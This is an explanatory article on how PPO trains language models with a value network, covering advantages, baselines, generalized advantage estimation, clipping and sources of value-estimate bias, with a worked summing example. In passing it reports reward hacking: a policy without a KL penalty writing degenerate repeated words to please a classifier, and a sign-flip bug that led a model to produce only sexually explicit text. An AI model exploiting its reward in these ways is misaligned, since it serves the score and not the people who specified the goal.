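# Value networks in PPO finetuning of large language models: their limits and the alternatives

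## What does a value network do when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm from 2017, became the standard choice for this stage when developers began tuning chat assistants on human feedback.

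PPO trains two networks together. The first is the language model, called the policy because it gives every possible next token a probability. The second is the value network, or critic, which takes a partial response and outputs a single number, a prediction of the reward that the finished response will earn. The value network doesn't generate text, and developers can discard it after training.

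Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, count four models in the usual set-up for reinforcement learning from human feedback: the policy, the value network, a reward model that scores complete responses, and a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage, used to keep the policy from drifting too far. The reward model stays fixed during training. The value network predicts the reward model's score from a partial response, and its predictions have to change during training because the expected score depends on how well the current policy can complete that response.

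### Text generation as a decision process

In the mathematics of reinforcement learning, an agent in some state picks an action, moves to a new state and collects a reward. This is called a Markov decision process, and text fits it easily. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gives the usual mapping. The state $s_t$ is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens written so far, also called the prefix. The action $a_t$ is the next token, and the new state is the prefix with that token appended.

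When a language model adds the word "pairs" to a prefix, the result is always that prefix followed by "pairs", whereas a cup pushed by a robot may stop in different places. The only randomness in the process comes from the policy's sampling of tokens, which makes some of the formulas below simpler than their counterparts in robotics.

The reward is zero at every token except the last. In *Hista and Numca* (2026), a response ends when the policy emits an end-of-text marker or reaches a length limit, and it is scored only then. For open-ended tasks, the score usually comes from a reward model, which developers train on pairs of responses to score the one people preferred higher. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) gave a response 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

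Besides giving a reward at the end of the response, many implementations penalize the policy slightly at each token for departing from the frozen reference model. Shen and colleagues include this penalty in the token-level rewards, while Kazemnejad and colleagues put it in the training loss and leave the rewards at zero until the response is complete. Keeping the penalty out of the rewards simplifies the arithmetic, and the choice doesn't change anything important about value networks.

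### Return, value and advantage

The return from time $t$ is the total reward collected from there to the end of the response:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k .$$

With a single reward at the end, $G_t$ is the same number at every token, namely the final score. (In other applications later rewards often count for less than earlier ones. Responses always end, so work on language models generally leaves this discounting out.)

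The value of a state is the expected return if the current policy writes the rest:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right].$$

When a checker gives 1 or 0, this is simply the probability that the policy goes on to reach a correct answer. Now fix the next token as well, and call the expected return $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$. Write $r$ for the reward that arrives with this token and $s'$ for the prefix once the token is in place. The advantage of the token is the difference

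$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s) = r + V^{\pi}(s') - V^{\pi}(s).$$

It measures how much better the chosen token is than what the policy does on average from that prefix. The last expression holds exactly because appending a token is deterministic, a point that Kazemnejad and colleagues make in a footnote. In practice it means that anyone who knows the values knows the advantages too, by subtraction. (The value after the final token is zero, since no reward can follow.)

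In an invented example, a prompt asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 346, and the policy writes a correct solution in four steps. Before it starts, its chance of success is 0.4, because it often adds the numbers one by one and makes a mistake.

| Step | Value before the step | Final reward | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Writes out 1 + 2 + … + 346 | 0.4 | | 0 |
| 2. Pairs the first number with the last, so that each pair makes 347 | 0.4 | | 0.5 |
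| 3. Counts 173 pairs | 0.9 | | 0 |
| 4. Multiplies 173 by 347 and answers 60,031 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

Writing out the sum doesn't change the chance of success, because the policy would have done something equivalent anyway. Pairing the numbers raises the chance from 0.4 to 0.9. Counting the pairs is routine, so the chance stays at 0.9. The multiplication could still have gone wrong one time in ten, so getting it right raises the chance to 1. A perfect value network would output the numbers in the second column, from which we could tell that only the second step mattered much.

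The four advantages sum to 0.6, which is the final reward minus the starting value, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. For the same reason, a step's advantage is the sum of its tokens' advantages. The total therefore depends only on how much the final reward differs from the reward predicted at the start, and the intermediate values determine how that total is divided among the steps. If the policy had ended with a wrong answer, the advantages would have summed to −0.4.

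Advantages also average to zero over everything the policy might have done at a given point. If the policy finds the pairing idea one time in three, its other attempts must succeed 15% of the time on average, since 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.15 = 0.4. Those attempts have an average advantage of 0.15 − 0.4 = −0.25.

Real solutions can look much like this one. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated a model's chance of success after each step of its solutions to problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. They split the solutions into steps at line breaks and punctuation, avoided splitting formulas, and tried to divide any step longer than 100 characters. In their example response, a single step is critical, and the model always finishes correctly after it. Across a larger sample, most steps had little or no advantage over the step before.

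### The policy gradient and the problem of credit

Training aims to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. The gradient of $J$ is the direction in which to move them. No one can sum over all possible responses, but an identity from calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi \,\nabla \log \pi$, turns the sum into an average that sampled responses can estimate. For a given prompt:

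$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, R(x,y) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right].$$

This is the policy gradient. The term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, called the score, is the direction that makes token $a_t$ more likely after prefix $s_t$. Training samples a response, gets its reward, and pushes up the probability of every token in the response in proportion to that reward.

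In the example, every step therefore gets a weight of 1, so writing out the sum is reinforced as strongly as the pairing idea. A failed response has reward 0 and contributes no update, even to discourage the step that ruined it. The method still works on average because the pairing idea appears more often in successful solutions than in failed ones, but it takes many responses for this difference to show.

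The credit assignment problem is working out which actions caused a reward. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) attribute the difficulty to the long delay between an action and its effect on the reward. They call value functions an elegant solution because these can estimate how good an action was before the reward arrives. They were training simulated robots to run. With language models, long responses make the delay worse. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain that the gradient estimate adds up one random score per token, so its noise grows with length as in a random walk, and the same uncertain final outcome then multiplies every term. They show training runs on an 8-billion-parameter model that improve at first and then collapse as the size of the gradient surges, and they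 attribute the surge to this noise.

### Baselines

An estimate's bias is the difference between the true value and the average of infinitely many repeated estimates. Its variance is the average squared distance of individual estimates from that average. More samples reduce the variance but not the bias.

The policy gradient above is unbiased and has high variance. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$, a number that may depend on the prefix but not on the token chosen next. The expected gradient stays the same, because the term that the baseline adds is zero on average:

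$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, b(s)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right] = b(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

$$= b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0 .$$

Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so pushing all the possible tokens up by the same amount cancels out. The only property of $b$ that the proof uses is that it does not depend on the sampled token, so the result holds even if $b$ predicts the return badly. The proof also assumes that the responses were sampled from the policy being updated. In practice they often come from a slightly different version, and implementations correct for this with probability ratios, which they clip or truncate. Han and Hu point out that with clipped or truncated ratios, a constant shift in the rewards changes the expected gradient.

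Subtracting a baseline makes the size of each update depend on how far the reward is from what was expected. Suppose the policy succeeds on a prompt 98% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Without a baseline, each success raises the probability of every token in the response at full strength, even though success was expected. With a baseline of 0.98, the weight on a success falls from 1 to 0.02, while the rare failure gets a weight of −0.98, which strongly lowers the probability of its tokens.

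The second step of the example shows the size of the effect. We can treat it as a choice between pairing the numbers (probability one third) and doing something else, controlled by a single parameter, the log-odds of pairing. The true gradient is then about 0.167. An estimate from one response has a variance of about 0.117 with no baseline and 0.037 with the value, 0.4, as the baseline. Subtracting the value therefore reduces the variance about as much as sampling three times as many responses would.

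The value is not quite the best baseline, though several papers write as if it were. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it the variance-minimizing choice. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) is more careful: the value is the best predictor of the reward, while the baseline with the least variance also depends on the size of the scores, which are expensive to compute. *KL for a KL* (2026) derives that baseline as a weighted average of returns, in which tokens with larger scores count for more, and notes that people use the plain value in practice. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) gives the exact price of using any other baseline $b$ in place of the best one, $b^*$:

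$$\text{extra variance} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \rVert^2 \mid s\,\right]\,(b - b^*)^2 .$$

In the example, $b^*$ is 0.65, which would reduce the variance to 0.023. Any sensible baseline therefore achieves most of the reduction, which fits the more cautious statement by Schulman and colleagues that the advantage gives "almost the lowest possible variance". Because the formula squares the baseline's error, small errors add very little variance, but the added variance grows quickly as the error increases.

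With the value as baseline, and with the expected return after each token in place of the observed one, the policy gradient takes the form that PPO builds on:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right].$$

Tokens that beat the policy's average become more likely, and tokens that fall short of it become less likely.

### Monte Carlo estimates and bootstrapping

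The true values of a real policy are unknown, so PPO estimates them with a value network, $\hat V$, trained by regression. For each prefix of a sampled response, training reduces the squared difference between the network's output and the return the response went on to receive. The mean minimizes the average squared error, so a network that fits perfectly, on enough data, would output the expected return, which is the value.

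There are two ways to estimate the advantage of a step. The first takes the return that the response earned and subtracts the value network's output as a baseline, $G_t - \hat V(s_t)$. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning that it uses the observed outcomes of sampled responses. By the proof above, it adds no bias to the gradient even if $\hat V$ is wrong, but it is noisy. If a prefix has value 0.4 and the return is either 1 or 0, the return's standard deviation is about 0.49, larger than the value itself. Averaging the returns of many continuations of the same prefix reduces this noise. Kazemnejad and colleagues used 256 continuations to approximate the true value, which cuts the standard deviation to at most about 0.03. An ordinary PPO run has only one continuation per prefix, the response itself.

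Even with perfect values, the Monte Carlo advantage estimates for the four steps of the example are 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, while the true advantages are 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.1. The first step, writing out the sum, gets 0.6 instead of 0 because a good idea happened to follow it. In other responses the same step is followed by failure and gets −0.4, so its estimates average out to 0 over many samples.

The other way to estimate the advantage is bootstrapping, which replaces the reward observed after the current step with the value network's prediction at the next state: $r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$. With a perfect network, this would give the true advantages, 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.1, from a single response without noise. In robotics, some noise would remain even with a perfect network, because the same action can lead to different states.

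Suppose the network wrongly outputs 0.6 instead of 0.9 for the prefix that ends with the pairing step. Bootstrapping then gives that step an advantage of 0.2 and the counting of pairs an advantage of 0.3. The total is still 0.6, but the routine counting step gets more credit than the pairing idea that solved the problem. Sampling more responses does not help, because the estimate uses the same wrong value every time. With the Monte Carlo estimate, the same error only shifts the baseline of the counting step. A success from there gets 0.4 instead of 0.1 and a failure gets −0.6 instead of −0.9, and the shift cancels on average.

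Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance. High variance requires more samples, but a biased gradient can keep training from converging, or lead it to a poor solution, however many samples there are. They still accept some bias to reduce variance substantially. PPO adopted their method, generalized advantage estimation, which mixes observed returns with the value network's bootstrapped predictions. The parameter λ sets how much the mixture relies on the value network.

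## How does PPO finetune a language model, step by step?

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. The ordinary policy gradient allows one update per batch of samples. Making several would reduce the sampling needed, but it often changed the policy so much that performance collapsed. PPO limits how much one batch can change each action's probability, so training can use the batch for several updates.

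In their robot experiments, the value network shared no parameters with the policy. The paper also gives a combined loss for a single network with two outputs, one for the action probabilities and one for the value. In their 2015 paper on generalized advantage estimation, Schulman and colleagues had called sharing parameters an "enticing possibility", because the policy and value function could then use the same features of the input.

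*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied PPO to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. People picked the best of four outputs, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. PPO then trained GPT-2, the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The policy and the value function shared one network. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach GPT-2 to write in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. With 60,000 comparisons, it learned to summarize, mostly by copying whole sentences from the source.

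A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), by many of the same people, gave the value network its own parameters so that its updates could not damage the pretrained policy early in training. In a direct comparison, the separate network led to higher reward. Some of the gain may have come from initialization, because a separate value network can start as a copy of the reward model and a shared one can't. The paper does not measure the two effects separately. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries.

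In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended this method from summaries to a wide range of instructions. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations (supervised finetuning), then trained a reward model on human rankings, and then ran PPO on about 31,000 prompts. Their labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. PPO alone made the model worse at some standard language tests, but mixing in updates on pretraining text reduced this decline.

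A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), says PPO dominated the early large systems because it combined a learned reward with control over how far the policy drifts. Neither advantage depends much on the value network, which language-model developers adopted along with the rest of the algorithm.

### How developers build the value network, and what it costs in memory

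Developers build a value network from an existing language model. The language model represents each token as a vector of numbers, and its final layer turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Developers copy the model and replace the final layer with a scalar head, which is a layer with a single output. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model that Stiennon and colleagues used, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the scalar head has only about 4,096 weights.

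Because the model reads from left to right, the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. A single pass over a finished response therefore gives a value for every prefix.

Kazemnejad and colleagues describe the supervised finetuned model and the reward model as two common starting points for the copy. A reward model already has a scalar head, and its outputs are on the right scale. Stiennon and colleagues started from theirs. However, a reward model has learned to score only complete responses, which biases the value network's first predictions on partial ones. When a program checks the answers, there is no reward model to copy, so the supervised model is the natural choice.

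During training, four networks have to be in memory. Only the policy and the value network change, but each of these needs much more memory than a frozen network. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, in addition to the parameter and its gradient. At four bytes for each of the four numbers, that comes to 16 bytes per parameter. A frozen network needs only its weights, which can take two bytes each. For models with 7 billion parameters, the arithmetic is:

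| Network | Changes during training | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | yes | 112 GB |
| Value network | yes | 112 GB |
| Reward model | no | 14 GB |
| Reference model | no | 14 GB |

The value network accounts for 44% of the 252 GB. These figures exclude the memory for intermediate results and for generating text. Developers can spread the total memory load over several processors or use a smaller value network. Stiennon and colleagues kept the policy, value network and reward model the same size, and named the extra memory as the drawback of separate networks.

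### Sampling and scoring responses

In each iteration, the policy writes a response to every prompt in a batch. The program stores the probability the policy gave each sampled token, because the policy update will need it. For their 6.7-billion-parameter model, Stiennon and colleagues sampled 256 responses per batch and a million in total, or about 3,900 iterations.

The reward model then scores the complete responses. Stiennon and colleagues had trained it on pairs of summaries by minimizing

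$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{better}}) - r(x,y_{\text{worse}})\big),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores matters here, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. They shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the outputs of the original model.

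Developers can also override the reward model with simple rules. In the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues wanted each continuation to reach the end of a sentence, so they gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place.

### The penalty for drifting from the reference model

A reward model is only reliable on text that resembles its training data. To keep the policy near such text, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same:

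$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} .$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. This gives the reward at each token:

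$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Stiennon and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$. With that value, the KL term lowers the reward by 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035, when the model chooses a token that training has made twice as likely as it was under the reference model, and raises it by the same amount when training has made the token half as likely. On average over the tokens the model samples, the term can't raise the reward, because the KL divergence is never negative.

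Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty to produce text that a classifier of product reviews would rate as positive, and it ended up writing strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!". With the penalty, the policy has to produce high-scoring text that the reference model could plausibly have written.

They also give a formula for the best policy that this objective allows:

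$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} .$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, which they used for news summaries, if one response scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times larger under the optimal policy than under the reference model. Long training can therefore move the policy far from the reference model despite the penalty. In a small experiment where they could estimate the optimum, the policy was still well short of it after 2 million samples, and longer training closed most of the gap.

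Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. To make runs comparable, Ziegler and colleagues sometimes set a target distance and adjusted $\beta$ by at most 2% at a time, raising it when the policy was too far away and lowering it when the policy was too close.

When the penalty is part of the reward, the return includes all future penalties, so the value network has to predict them along with the final score. The worked example below leaves the penalty out.

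### Generalized advantage estimation

The value network reads each finished response and outputs a value for every prefix. PPO combines these values with the rewards to get an advantage for each token. Its method, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), starts from the one-step bootstrapped estimate:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

The estimate could instead use the observed rewards for $k$ tokens and only then turn to the value network:

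$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = r_t + \dots + r_{t+k-1} + \hat V(s_{t+k}) - \hat V(s_t) = \delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \dots + \delta_{t+k-1}.$$

The two expressions are equal because the intermediate values cancel. When $k$ reaches the end of the response, nothing remains to predict, so both become the Monte Carlo estimate.

Schulman and colleagues average over all values of $k$, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ each time:

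$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k \ge 1} \lambda^{k-1}\, \hat A_t^{(k)} .$$

The factor $1-\lambda$ makes the weights sum to 1. The term $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate that looks more than $l$ tokens ahead, and the weights of those estimates sum to $(1-\lambda)(\lambda^l + \lambda^{l+1} + \dots) = \lambda^l$. The average therefore simplifies to

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

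Programs compute it backwards from the last token, using $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda \hat A_{t+1}$.

We can calculate the advantages for the four-step solution to the problem of summing 1 to 346, treating each step as one action. An accurate value network outputs 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9 before the four steps, and the final reward is 1, so the δ terms are 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.1. With λ = 0.95, the advantage is 0.1 for the last step, 0 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for the third, 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.095 ≈ 0.59 for the second, and 0.95 × 0.59 ≈ 0.56 for the first. The table also shows a response with the same first three steps and a mistake in the final multiplication.

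| Final answer | λ | 1. Writes out the sum | 2. Pairs the numbers | 3. Counts the pairs | 4. Multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| Right | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Wrong | 0.95 | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.86 | −0.9 |
| Wrong | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Setting λ to 0 gives pure bootstrapping, and setting it to 1 gives the Monte Carlo estimate. With λ = 0, the pairing idea gets an advantage of 0.5 whether or not the multiplication later succeeds, and a mistake in the multiplication lowers only the multiplication's own advantage. With λ = 1, the pairing idea gets 0.6 when the multiplication succeeds and −0.4 when it fails. The policy makes the mistake one time in ten, so over many responses the pairing idea still averages 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.5.

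So if the value network were accurate, λ = 0 would be the best choice. To see what λ does when the network is wrong, it helps to write the estimate out in full for a response whose only reward, $R$, comes at the end, with $n$ actions left to take:

$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{n-1} R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \lambda^{k-1}\, \hat V(s_{t+k}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

The first two terms estimate the return as a weighted average of the reward the response earned and the values the network predicted along the way. The last term is the baseline, and errors in it don't bias the policy gradient.

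Suppose again that the network outputs 0.6 instead of 0.9 after the pairing step. With λ = 0, that prediction has a weight of 1 in the pairing step's advantage, which falls from 0.5 to 0.2. With λ = 0.95, the weight is 0.05, and the advantage falls only from 0.590 to 0.575. With λ = 1, the advantage doesn't change. A λ close to 1 therefore makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in the next few predictions, but leaves most of the noise in it.

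But the protection weakens as responses get longer, because in real training each token is a separate action. At the first token of a 48-token summary, about the longest that Stiennon and colleagues wanted, λ = 0.95 gives the observed score a weight of 0.95⁴⁷, or about 9%. The network's predictions for later prefixes make up the other 91%. In a solution of several hundred tokens, the observed score's weight at the first token is practically zero, so λ = 0.95 can do harm if the value network is poor. Some later methods therefore adjust λ to the length of the response.

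The practice of setting λ slightly below 1 comes from robotics. Schulman and colleagues found that values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best for their simulated robots, and that setting λ to 0 caused too much bias and poor performance. On one task, getting a two-legged robot to stand up, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.95 for summarization, which is within that range, but the robot results don't show that the same range should suit text.

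### The clipped policy update

PPO now uses the advantages to update the policy. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both went over each batch four times. After the first change, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, so PPO keeps track of the ratio between the new and the old probability of each token:

$$w_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

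At the start of the update every ratio is 1. The objective, which training maximizes, is

$$L^{\text{clip}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(w_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\right)\right].$$

The clip function replaces a ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$ and a ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$. A typical $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The effect depends on the sign of the advantage:

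| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | raises the probability | raises the probability | no effect |
| Negative advantage | no effect | lowers the probability | lowers the probability |

Suppose we treat the pairing idea, which the policy finds one time in three, as a single token with advantage 0.5. Raising its probability increases the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2, at a probability of 0.4. Beyond that, the objective is flat, so this sample's gradient is zero. For an alternative with probability two thirds and advantage −0.25, lowering the probability increases the objective until the ratio reaches 0.8, at a probability of about 0.53.

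The minimum in the formula matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. Updates for other tokens might lower the probability of the pairing idea to 0.2, a ratio of 0.6. With clipping alone, the objective would be flat there too, and the sample would provide no gradient to correct the mistake. PPO takes the smaller of the two quantities, which in this case is the unclipped one, so the gradient from the sample still raises the probability.

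Clipping doesn't strictly limit how far a ratio can move. Once a ratio has passed 1.2, the objective doesn't pull it back, and updates for other tokens can push it further. Clipping also doesn't correct errors in the advantages. If the value network's errors give a good token a negative advantage, PPO can still lower that token's probability by about a fifth in that iteration.

Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Without clipping, the average score was −0.39, worse than random. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2 it was 0.82, and values of 0.1 and 0.3 gave 0.76 and 0.70. A KL penalty on the difference between the new and old policies scored 0.74 at best. The networks were very small and the tasks were chosen because they took little compute, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about language models.

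That KL penalty is separate from the one in the reward. It discourages large changes within a single iteration, as clipping does. The penalty in the reward is based on the total distance from the frozen reference model. A policy could satisfy the clipping limit at every iteration and still drift far from the reference over thousands of them, so language-model developers use both a per-iteration limit and the penalty in the reward.

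### The value update

The value network trains on the same batch. With $\phi$ for its parameters and $T$ for the length of the response, Kazemnejad and colleagues write its loss as

$$L_V(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\hat V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\right)^2\right].$$

Suppose the network outputs 0.6 for the prefix that ends with the pairing step. A response that succeeds has a return of 1 and raises the output in proportion to the gap of 0.4, while one that fails has a return of 0 and lowers it in proportion to the gap of 0.6. With nine successes for every failure, the average change is proportional to 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.3 upwards, and it reaches zero when the output is 0.9, the true value. With only one response per prefix, though, the network has to learn the 0.9 from similar prefixes in other responses.

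A common alternative to using the observed return as the target is to use the old prediction plus the GAE advantage, $\hat V_{\text{old}}(s_t) + \hat A_t$, which means the network trains partly on its own earlier predictions. In the 2015 paper, Schulman and colleagues tried both targets on robots and noticed no difference.

PPO computes the advantages with the value network as it was before the update. If the network trained on the batch first, it could memorize the returns. In the extreme case, it would fit every response so well that all the δ terms would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

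Too large a change in the value network can also cause trouble, because the network may overfit to the latest batch. Schulman and colleagues limited how far its predictions could move in each iteration. PPO implementations often do something similar with clipping:

$$\max\left[\left(\hat V_\phi - G_t\right)^2,\; \left(\text{clip}(\hat V_\phi,\, \hat V_{\text{old}} - \epsilon_V,\, \hat V_{\text{old}} + \epsilon_V) - G_t\right)^2\right].$$

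Once a prediction has moved more than $\epsilon_V$ towards its target, its loss term contributes no further gradient on this batch. This steadies training but slows the correction of badly wrong predictions.

If the policy and the value network share parameters, one optimizer has to serve both. Schulman and colleagues then maximize the sum

$$L^{\text{clip}} - c_1 L_V + c_2 S,$$

where $S$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its choices are, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are weights that the developer sets. With separate networks, $c_1$ no longer matters, since each network has its own loss. That leaves one fewer setting to tune, in addition to protecting the policy from the value network's updates.

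After both updates, the program discards the batch, and the new policy generates the next set of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes PPO's heavy use of computation to repeated sampling, policy updates and value estimation. Any method that trains on the policy's own responses needs repeated sampling and policy updates, but only methods with a value network need value estimation.

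### Settings and implementation details

PPO's formulas leave many choices open, so a weak result may reflect poor settings. Before comparing PPO with other methods, Kazemnejad and colleagues searched over the KL coefficient, the batch and minibatch sizes, λ and the number of passes over each batch. They also adopted the practices in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which documents the design choices used to closely reproduce the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues. The reproduction used open Pythia models of several sizes and showed how PPO's results changed with model size.

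*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) studied PPO's stability on language models and proposed a more stable variant called PPO-max. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), the study explains that PPO works because it constrains the policy through clipped ratios or KL penalties. The statistical review gives a similar explanation for PPO's early success, and the value network has no special role in either explanation.

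Some details outside the algorithm also affected results. Stiennon and colleagues found that storing the weights at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision improved reinforcement learning. They used 32-bit weights for all their PPO runs, which doubled the memory per weight. Ziegler and colleagues once introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

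## Why are value estimates biased in language settings?

Papers on value networks use "bias" for two problems. One is a wrong prediction, such as an output of 0.6 for a prefix whose value is 0.9. The other is a wrong update, which would differ from the true policy gradient even when averaged over unlimited samples. Value networks make wrong predictions on text for several reasons, and whether these errors lead to wrong updates depends mainly on λ.

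### When a wrong prediction biases the update

With λ = 1, the value network's prediction is only a baseline, so its errors add noise to the update but no bias. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) uses λ = 1 in all its experiments and advises against lower values of λ because they bias training.

With λ below 1, errors in later predictions matter too. Write $e(s)$ for $\hat V(s) - V^{\pi}(s)$, and set it to 0 once the response is complete. Adding up the errors over all later prefixes gives the average advantage estimate for a token:

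$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A_t \mid s_t,a_t] = A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) - e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k \ge 1}\lambda^{k-1}\,\mathbb{E}[e(s_{t+k}) \mid s_t,a_t].$$

The error $e(s_t)$ is the same for every possible next token, so it cancels. Later prefixes contain the chosen token, so their errors can differ between choices, and these differences bias the update.

In the problem of summing 1 to 346, the policy pairs the numbers one time in three, and the true gradient for that choice is 0.167. Suppose the network outputs 0.6 after the pairing step, where the correct value is 0.9, and the correct average of 0.15 after the alternatives. With λ = 0, the gradient falls to 0.1. If the network is instead 0.1 too high after every step, it outputs 1.0 after pairing and an average of 0.25 after the alternatives. The difference is still 0.75, so the gradient is still 0.167.

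Schulman and colleagues interpret the δ terms as substitute rewards that arrive sooner than the real one. If the values are accurate, all the δ terms after the current one average zero, and giving them less weight removes only noise. If one prediction is too high, it raises the δ term before it and lowers the one after it by the same amount. A λ below 1 gives the later term less weight, so it cancels only part of the error.

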